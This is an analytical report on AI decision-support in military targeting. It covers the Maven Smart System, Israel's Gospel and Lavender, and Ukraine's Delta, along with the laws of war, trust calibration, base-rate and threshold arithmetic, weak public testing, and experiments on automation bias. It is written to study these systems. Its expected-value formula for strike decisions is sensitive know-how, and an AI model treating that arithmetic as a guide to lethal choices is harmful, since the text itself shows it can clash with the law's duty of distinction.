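# Trust in Algorithmic Targeting: Explainability, Human Fatigue and the Delegation of Lethal Force

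## What decisions do military algorithms make today?

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to help an armed force choose what to attack and how. Armed forces have used computers for this work for decades. Air-defence programs detect aircraft, and other software calculates a plane's range from its fuel and speed. These programs follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, such as years of drone video, and apply them to new footage. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, that people often find it hard to follow how such a system gets from input to output.

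Most military algorithms do not fire weapons. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats and scholars have mostly debated autonomous weapons, though decision-support systems may already have more influence on how armies use force.

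### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for an enemy rocket launcher parked under trees near a village. The attack is imaginary, but most of the tools in it are ones that officials or manufacturers have described for the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform. The government owns Maven, and the software company Palantir develops it.

The first task is to find the target, such as a launcher. Drones and satellites film far more ground than people can watch, and in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones recorded around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage. Maven's computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, scan the video and draw a yellow box around whatever resembles a target. This account comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington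 that relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and Pentagon demonstrations. The software is making a kind of decision here, because its boxes determine which few patches of ground an analyst will look at, and if it misses a launcher, a human may never look there.

An analyst then has to identify what is in the box. According to Defense One (2026), Maven helps by checking the detection against other records, cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as military intelligence databases. Blue boxes on the same map mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, according to CSIS.

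Once the analyst confirms the launcher, it joins a list of candidate targets that software can rank. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a ranked list that an analyst might see, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each entry. The commander can depart from the ranking, but anyone who starts at the top lets the software choose what comes first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it.

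Algorithms help officers choose a weapon. In Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration of the same sequence, from an observed threat to a set of options from which the commander picks one.

An estimate of civilian harm depends on the choice of weapon. In a hypothetical case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target is about to move and only aircraft already on station can reach it in time. Their munition has a larger blast radius and could kill more villagers, so the software recalculates the expected harm. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. The example doesn't show how accurate such estimates are in a real war.

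According to official accounts, a person approves each attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

After approval, the software can take over again. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports an example from Palantir representatives in which a message goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. The company's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the process and that armed forces can automate targeting as far as they want within the law. These are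 a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but they suggest that a person may have very little to do between detection and impact.

In the last step, assessment, Maven's users watch the effects of the strike through drone and satellite feeds, and the software helps them assess the damage. An analyst judges whether the launcher is gone, and a commander decides whether to strike again. Pictures of wreckage are good evidence that a bomb hit what it was aimed at, but much weaker evidence that the target was correctly chosen, especially if it was a person inside a building.

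In the usual account, a human keeps the final decision while software does a large and growing share of the work that leads up to it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and Maven and similar systems are used for intelligence work.

### What the law asks of the people who decide

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan and order an attack.

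Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. For example, an army may bomb an enemy launcher but not the farmhouse beside it just because the farmer supports the other side.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a rocket launcher has no rockets left and a strike would probably kill thirty civilians sheltering next to it, the commander has to call off the strike, even though the launcher is a lawful target.

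Precautions are all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. An officer might send a drone to look again, or wait until villagers have left the field.

Of these legal requirements, distinction is the closest to what an image classifier does, but only for objects with a recognisable shape. A civilian casualty estimate supplies one side of the proportionality comparison, but somebody still has to judge the military advantage of destroying the target, such as a launcher.

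### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The US definition, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same words. According to Outlook India, sensors detect features such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with a target profile that people set beforehand. The person who switches it on may therefore not know which object it will hit, or when.

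Flying without a pilot does not make a weapon autonomous under the definition used by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). It excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, ordinary drones and even loitering munitions, which circle until the right moment, so long as a person has already picked the target. Old and crude devices can come close to meeting the definition. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired Air Force officer Dean Korsak uses the landmine to illustrate the problem, because once in the ground it cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall.

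Military writers often classify systems by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it attacks without supervision. States have not agreed on these terms as legal categories, and a person's actual control varies with how engineers built the system, how the army uses it and whether anyone still has time to stop an attack. An article in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the terms because they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. That objection seems fair up to a point, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. The article proposes emphasising the human judgment that authorises force before a weapon is deployed, but this leaves open how much the authorising officer knew.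 Nadibaidze and colleagues worry about the same gap in decision support, where a person formally in the loop may rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI "controlling" it. The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to software like Palantir's, which runs the chain both before and after a single human tap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would redefine autonomous weapons to include software that commands drones if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning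 as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. Governments agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, without a mandate for a binding treaty.

### The systems in use in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 to work through a backlog of drone video, which by 2019 came to more than 4 million hours. Google helped at first but left after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took its place. The platform that grew out of the project drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. It has since added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let analysts query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this, though President Trump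 ordered federal agencies in 2026 to stop using it within six months.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. Pentagon officials put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command in the service (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February, drove the growth. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, and he later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. An earlier assessment of army exercises found that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell of more than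 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These numbers all measure speed and volume, and none measures the share of targets that analysts identified correctly. The campaign's first day included the bombing of a primary school in Minab. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. The head of the agency that has supplied many of Maven's vision models claimed in 2024 that the models meet or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how well the whole targeting chain performs, including the people in it.

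Israel's military called its May 2021 fighting in Gaza the first AI war. Two of its systems, Gospel and Lavender, became widely known after October 2023, largely through the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, whose reporters relied on unnamed intelligence officers. They reported that Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores individual people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The military describes its tools more modestly, as data processing that helps analysts cross-reference information. It says human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Accounts differ on how much officers checked Lavender's names before approving them.

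When software spots a launcher, an analyst can look at the picture and disagree. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture, so software has to infer it from traces such as contacts and movements. The US National Security Agency reportedly did something similar in Pakistan with a program called Skynet, which went through phone records and gave high scores to people whose travel and calls resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. An analyst who doubts such a score must go back to the records or find other intelligence.

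Ukraine uses both kinds of system. Delta, a decision-support system that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. By CSIS's count, a small piloted drone still needs three to six people to hit one target. It also needs a radio link, which the enemy jams. Jamming is the practical reason for putting target recognition on board, and such functions are now routine in Ukraine. In June 2026 the defence ministry reported a new generation of interceptors that carry out much of the pursuit of an incoming attack drone by themselves, after an operator has selected the target and given the command to engage.

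The evidence on Russian systems is less clear. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some Russian drones can choose the exact object to hit after people have sent them to a place, as one apparently did at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that it did, but Russia has not publicly confirmed this.

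### Trust, reliance and two claims

Trust here means the belief that a system will do its job well enough to depend on. Reliance means acting on the system's output, whether or not one trusts it. An officer with three hundred yellow boxes to clear before dawn may have no time to do anything except rely on software she does not trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task and in the conditions at hand. A detector that works well in open desert may work badly over a snowbound wood, in which case a commander who trusts it equally in both places has miscalibrated trust in at least one.

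Much of the argument about these systems rests on two claims. The first is that a commander must understand how an algorithm reaches its output before he can rightly trust it. On this view, the officer who approves the strike on the launcher has too little information to justify killing, because he sees only a box on a map and perhaps a confidence figure. The second is that handing the decision to a machine would save civilian lives, because a machine doesn't tire or feel fear or anger and so decides better than a soldier who has been awake for thirty hours. These claims conflict when the machine that makes fewer mistakes is also one that nobody can explain, since a commander who accepts both then has reason both to use it and to refuse it.

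## When is trust in a targeting algorithm justified?

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, an idea that comes from research on automation in ships, cockpits and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

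Lee and See sort people's grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is how often and how predictably the system has done the job. For the software that drew a box around the rocket launcher, that would be the share of its past boxes that held a real launcher. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. A commander who knows that engineers trained the detector on desert footage has reason to doubt it near a wooded village, even if its record is perfect. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do and whether the present use falls within that. Project Maven's first job was to sort drone video for analysts, and good results there don't by themselves support using the same detections to rank targets for attack.

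According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. People also infer one ground from another, for instance by assuming that a system with a good record uses a sound method, and they can be wrong. A detector might do well in trials because it has learned to recognise the tyre tracks that launchers leave in sand, and then miss every launcher on a paved road.

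Much of this describes how people come to trust machines rather than when they should. The more useful part for a commander is the account of how trust can fail to match a system's abilities. Besides calibration, Lee and See discuss resolution, which is how much trust changes with the system's ability, and specificity, which is whether trust is tied to a particular function at a particular time. An officer whose trust has low specificity trusts Maven as a whole, while one whose trust is more specific might trust its vehicle detections in clear weather but have a separate, perhaps much lower, opinion of its target rankings.

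General suspicion of automation may not help people much in judging when to trust a particular system. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, but say the idea needs more research.

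### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to the word "trust" here because they think people can rely on machines but never trust them. Trusting a person partly means expecting honesty or good will, which is why people can feel betrayed by a broken promise but not by a broken altimeter.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words ordinary people use in relation to trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. When people talk about trusting machines, they mostly mean performance trust. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality.

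If trust means only that, the disagreement is largely about vocabulary, and the officer looking at a box on a map needs the same evidence either way. The distinction can still keep a commander from mistaking reliability for safety. Wood describes a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never takes account of nearby civilians. It deserves a good deal of performance trust, but it isn't safe to leave alone. A system with safeguards that make it hold back more often may hit fewer targets and still be the better one to use. Wood adds that a regular army unit and a peacekeeping force could reasonably disagree about the same drone because they want different things from it.

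If software can't be sincere, as the objection holds, then any moral trust belongs with the people who designed, tested and deployed it. According to the RUSI paper, trust at the organisational level is the most difficult kind to get right and arguably the most critical.

### Learning a system as a handler learns a dog

Wood's own proposal is that soldiers become handlers of AI systems, as some already are of combat assault dogs. Handlers cannot inspect a dog's mind, and the dog will sometimes disobey, but armies still use such dogs because a handler knows the animal well enough to sense when it may misbehave.

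Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system. They would learn what data goes into it, watch the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would judge whether conditions were right for using it, and would halt a strike they thought too dangerous to civilians, even if an officer had ordered the task. After a mission they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have some say in retraining. They would also answer for what the system did, as a dog's handler does for the dog. Wood expects this long experience with the system to give handlers reliable gut feelings, which may be a faster check in combat than reviewing the data.

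Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable. One member of a bomb-disposal team ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Wood notes in a footnote that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but aren't always as good at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity that increases trust without improving prediction makes that trust less well calibrated. Wood proposes adding technical knowledge to the familiarity, which seems right, but the argument leaves open whether handlers would foresee failures better than ordinary operators.

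Intuition also depends on feedback. A dog's handler soon finds out whether there were explosives where the dog sat down, but an analyst who approves a building for attack may never learn that it was the wrong one. The proposal therefore suits a platoon with its own drone better than it suits Maven, which every service uses and engineers elsewhere keep changing. Most Maven users will never see the software in training and have to depend on figures that other people collect.

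### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose software scans 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lawful targets. It flags 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 18 targets and 49 other people, so only 27 percent of the people it flags are targets. An officer who hears "90 percent" and assumes that nine flags in ten are right has made a serious error.

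If the same software, with the same error rates, scans a group in which 300 of the 1,000 people are lawful targets, the proportion of flagged people who are lawful targets changes.

| | 20 targets in 1,000 | 300 targets in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Total flagged | 67 | 305 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 88.5% |
| Share of all 1,000 people classified correctly | 94.9% | 93.5% |

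The last row shows what people often mean by accuracy, and it is slightly higher in the case where most of the flags are wrong. Software that flagged nobody would classify 98 percent of the first group correctly.

The columns differ in their base rate, the share of targets among the people scanned. Developers often can't know it in advance. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, almost 95 percent of this software's flags would be right, but that figure is a poor guide to how many would be right in a town where one person in fifty is a fighter. The base rate also changes during a war. If an army kills many of the fighters in an area and others flee, fewer remain, and a larger share of the software's flags are false even though the code is the same.

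A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the 67 flagged people were checked against another source with the same error rates. It would flag about 16 of the 18 targets and two or three of the 49 others, so roughly 87 percent of the people flagged twice would be targets. Much of that gain disappears if both sources make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same phone records.

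### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory has a simple rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the value of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrongful one, with both measured against holding fire. On average, an attack gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. Attacking is better than holding fire only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and so

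p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 percent. In the group with 20 targets, a flag alone would justify an attack only for someone who thought a wrongful strike was at most a little more than a third as bad as a correct one is good. In the group with 300, a flag alone would be enough for someone who thought a wrongful strike was up to 7.7 times as bad.

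Anyone who sets software to forward every target above a certain confidence score has in effect chosen a ratio between C and B. That is a moral choice, and an engineer may have made it by leaving a default setting unchanged. The score may also differ from p, the probability that the target is real. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent probability only if someone has checked that about 80 percent of the targets with that score are real.

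Under the law of war, the principle of distinction forbids an officer to attack a person he believes to be a civilian, however valuable the target would be if he were wrong. The formula can permit such an attack, because a large enough B makes up for almost any doubt. If the person on the screen might be a senior enemy commander, the threshold falls, and killing someone who is probably a civilian can be judged worthwhile. In law, military advantage counts only under proportionality, which concerns strikes on lawful targets. No treaty sets a numerical level of certainty for distinction.

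The formula also compares only two options, attacking and holding fire. The duty to take precautions requires a commander to consider other options, and a p far above the threshold doesn't excuse him for failing to check again when he easily could have. B also goes mostly to the attacker, while C falls on people who had no part in the decision. Putting both into one sum assumes that the attacker is entitled to trade one against the other.

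A commander can still use the threshold as a minimum. If p is below it even with a value of C he would be ashamed to defend in public, there is no case for the strike, even before he considers the law.

### What testing can prove

All these calculations need error rates, which have to come from tests. A system that completes n trials without a mistake may still have a rare fault that the trials did not reveal. If its true error rate is e, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − e) to the power n. Statisticians commonly take the value of e at which that chance falls to 5 percent as the upper limit on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence. This value is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

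A test of 300 trials without an error supports the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 such trials support a claim of below 0.1 percent. One error in the 300 trials would raise the first limit to about 1.6 percent.

Even low error rates matter at the scale of recent campaigns. If 1 percent of the roughly 13,000 targets struck in Iran were the wrong ones, 130 targets would have been struck by mistake. At 0.1 percent, there would have been 13. Both rates are hypothetical, since nobody has published the real one.

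The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Three hundred frames of one parked lorry are closer to one trial than to 300. An error-free test record in the Nevada desert limits the likely error rate only in similar places. The rule does not account for distribution shift, the engineering term for a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

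Software updates cause the same problem, even when a unit stays where it is. Strictly speaking, the count of trials goes back to zero when the model changes, though testers can easily rerun the new version on old footage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has supplied many of Maven's vision models, also has a tool for training new models in the field. The agency's director said that this takes hours or days instead of months (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). That speed is valuable to a brigade facing an unfamiliar vehicle, but it's hard to see how anyone could run 3,000 realistic trials in that time. Maven's users can also build and release their own functions on top of a language model without writing code, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Replacing Claude with another company's model would be a larger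 change of the same kind.

An adapting enemy makes a test result less reliable than new terrain does. The statistics are valid only if cases in the field come up as if at random from the same pool as the test cases. But an opponent looks for cases the system gets wrong and produces more of them with decoys, camouflage, jamming or corrupted data. A detector that failed in 1 percent of trials might fail nearly every time against troops who had found camouflage netting that hides them from it.

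A test result is useful to a commander only if it comes with a record of the software version, the terrain, the sensors and any countermeasures the testers tried.

### What is publicly known about the tests

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging.

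The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), provides independent oversight, reporting to the Secretary and to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers systems ranging from trucks to submarines, so its figures provide little information about AI in particular. The office assessed the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. Some systems reached troops before any operational testing. In other cases, the tested version wasn't representative of the one in service, or there was too little data for a rigorous analysis. The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four of them fully effective. The report has no chapter on Maven, though the Pentagon may have tested it without publishing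 the results.

The test office also lost nearly 100 civilian posts after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to reduce its workforce, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congress's audit agency, GAO (2026), found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some remaining staff now cover weapons in fields where they lack expertise. Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid certain tests.

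NGA has its own scheme for accrediting models, and by May 2025 it had accredited two, one of which Maven uses. Whitworth said in the same speech that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then called the models' speed the best measure of the year's progress and reported that their time lag had improved by 80 percent. That figure is not evidence that the models can tell combatants from non-combatants, since a fast model can still be wrong.

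Accuracy figures are few and old. In December 2017, a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. According to figures that have circulated since 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse away from the deserts that dominated its training data. The two results aren't comparable because the tasks and conditions differed, and neither separates missed targets from false alarms.

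The 60 percent figure is dated and probably understates what Maven's vision models can do now, because such models have improved since. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer number. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public description of its programmes, claims "high accuracy" for Maven's ability to tell an object from a non-object. Without error rates and test conditions, an outsider can't use that claim in any of the calculations above.

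A new figure for the vision models would still not cover the people who use them. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that the model, data, screen, operators and chain of command should be tested together, at the speed of a real operation. They point out that AI companies mostly test language models in static settings, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover military decision support or the law of war. DOT&E also wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, but often can do so only through surveys.

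Shoker and Dorsey are also unimpressed by a Pentagon claim that two tools meant to protect civilians cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. One of the tools is a map layer in Maven that shows this environment. No independent party has verified the figure, and faster validation doesn't mean the information is correct. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove that a system can operate within the law before deploying it, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

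The military has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help the enemy. But it can still share that information with inspectors and the officers who use the system. DOT&E already writes a classified assessment of US missile defences every year, and it could do the same for Maven. Commanders would then at least have the test results. Researchers have begun to test with cadets whether such results change how far people rely on a system.

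## Do soldiers trust algorithms too much or too little?

Soldiers can trust a targeting algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the system does not flag. An analyst might, for example, confirm a farm lorry as a target because the software has drawn a box around it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when it is right. An analyst might dismiss a box drawn correctly around a rocket launcher, which could then fire on a town.

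Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI have worried mostly about automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often assume, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends. Until recently there was little evidence either way, because few researchers had run experiments on soldiers. The experiments that now exist mostly find less deference to software than the critics expected. But in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers trusted a machine that was wrong, which suggests that the critics' concern still has some basis.

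### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest of these experiments. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, ran them with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of Haifa. They replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used the replica in two experiments.

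The participants assessed intelligence from either human analysts or AI about simulated targets. The researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer more to software because it seems objective, or less because they doubted its abilities and didn't know who would answer for its errors. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. This preference was especially strong when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but he calls this "a single study with clear limitations" and urges caution about its findings.

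The experiment compares soldiers' trust in software with their trust in human analysts, so it can't establish whether they trust either the right amount. A unit that approved 98 percent of the targets proposed by its analysts and 90 percent of those proposed by its software would show the same preference for humans, but it might still be approving far too many of both. The preference is justified if the analysts are more reliable than the software, but it leads to avoidable deaths if the software is better. An experiment with invented targets can't determine which is true of the real system.

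The effect of collateral damage could also arise without any special dislike of algorithms. Suppose an officer thinks a target from a human analyst is 95 percent likely to be genuine and one from the software 85 percent. If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a correct one is good, the decision rule C / (B + C) sets the threshold at 75 percent, and the officer approves both targets. If each target is beside a block of flats and that ratio rises to nine, the threshold becomes 90 percent and only the analyst's target passes. The officer's opinion of the software hasn't changed, but the greater risk to civilians has made a small difference in confidence decisive.

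Trust also varied with "individual predispositions", according to the abstract. One of Schneier's readers, summarising the paper's tables in a comment, wrote that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this second-hand account is right, it is a problem for relying on human review as a safeguard, because a wish for revenge has no bearing on whether a target is lawful.

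### American cadets and bad advice

To measure automation bias directly, researchers need a task with a known right answer and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed participants pictures of aircraft and asked them to decide whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. Participants practised on five pictures, with feedback, then did ten rounds in which part of the plane was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to look.

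After each answer, an adviser offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser to participants as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still being tested. They decided at random whether its identification would be right. In some control rounds, participants received no advice.

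In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public participants came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn conducted in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. The main results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to work out the right answer.

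| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows both show how often people followed bad advice, but the second divides by all rounds and the third only by rounds in which the AI was wrong. Because the AI was wrong in only about half the rounds, the second row makes automation bias look about half as common as it was. An officer who wants to know what will happen when the software fails needs the third row. The third row's figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex.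 By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the AI was right in about half the rounds, rejecting good advice in 44 percent of all rounds would mean rejecting nearly nine-tenths of it, and it's hard to believe that cadets did so that often. More likely, in many of these rounds they had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is good evidence of how often people follow bad advice, but weak evidence of how often they refuse good advice.

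Lower trust in AI does not explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public. On a trust scale built from seven survey questions, the cadets scored 0.61 and the public 0.59. The cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly agreed. This resembles what Lee and See call specificity, since a person can think well of a technology and still doubt its advice about a particular plane.

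### Do soldiers respond to evidence of testing?

Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Describing it as an AI or a human made almost no difference. In the matched public sample, neither description had a significant effect, although among all 9,000 adults in the earlier study, people switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Giving more weight to a tested system than to an untested one is roughly what calibrated trust requires.

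However, Kahn and colleagues assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets responded to a claim about testing that they could not check. The claim was harmless in the experiment, but a manufacturer's unsupported claim of high accuracy might raise reliance in the same way.

Lushenko, of the US Army War College, published an experiment in 2025 on US officers' trust in AI that advises on strategy in an escalating crisis. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, which is some evidence against the idea that officers trust technology uncritically. But the experiment measured trust,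 not reliance, and the two can be only loosely connected. In the West Point results, the cadets and the public had almost the same trust score but behaved very differently.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy teaches all cadets about working with AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The two groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and far more of the cadets were men or studied science and engineering. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, so skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation.

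The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people from misjudging its advice is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn proposed in their earlier study that people who know almost nothing about AI tend to reject its advice, that those who know a little trust it too much, and that the bias levels off among those who know more. The results for the 9,000 adults followed this pattern, but only 25 of them answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about well-informed people. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 answered both correctly. Yet in the statistical model that compares cadets with the public, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they would follow bad advice, whereas being at West Point did, for reasons that can't be identified from the model.

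### Gunners who ignored the labels

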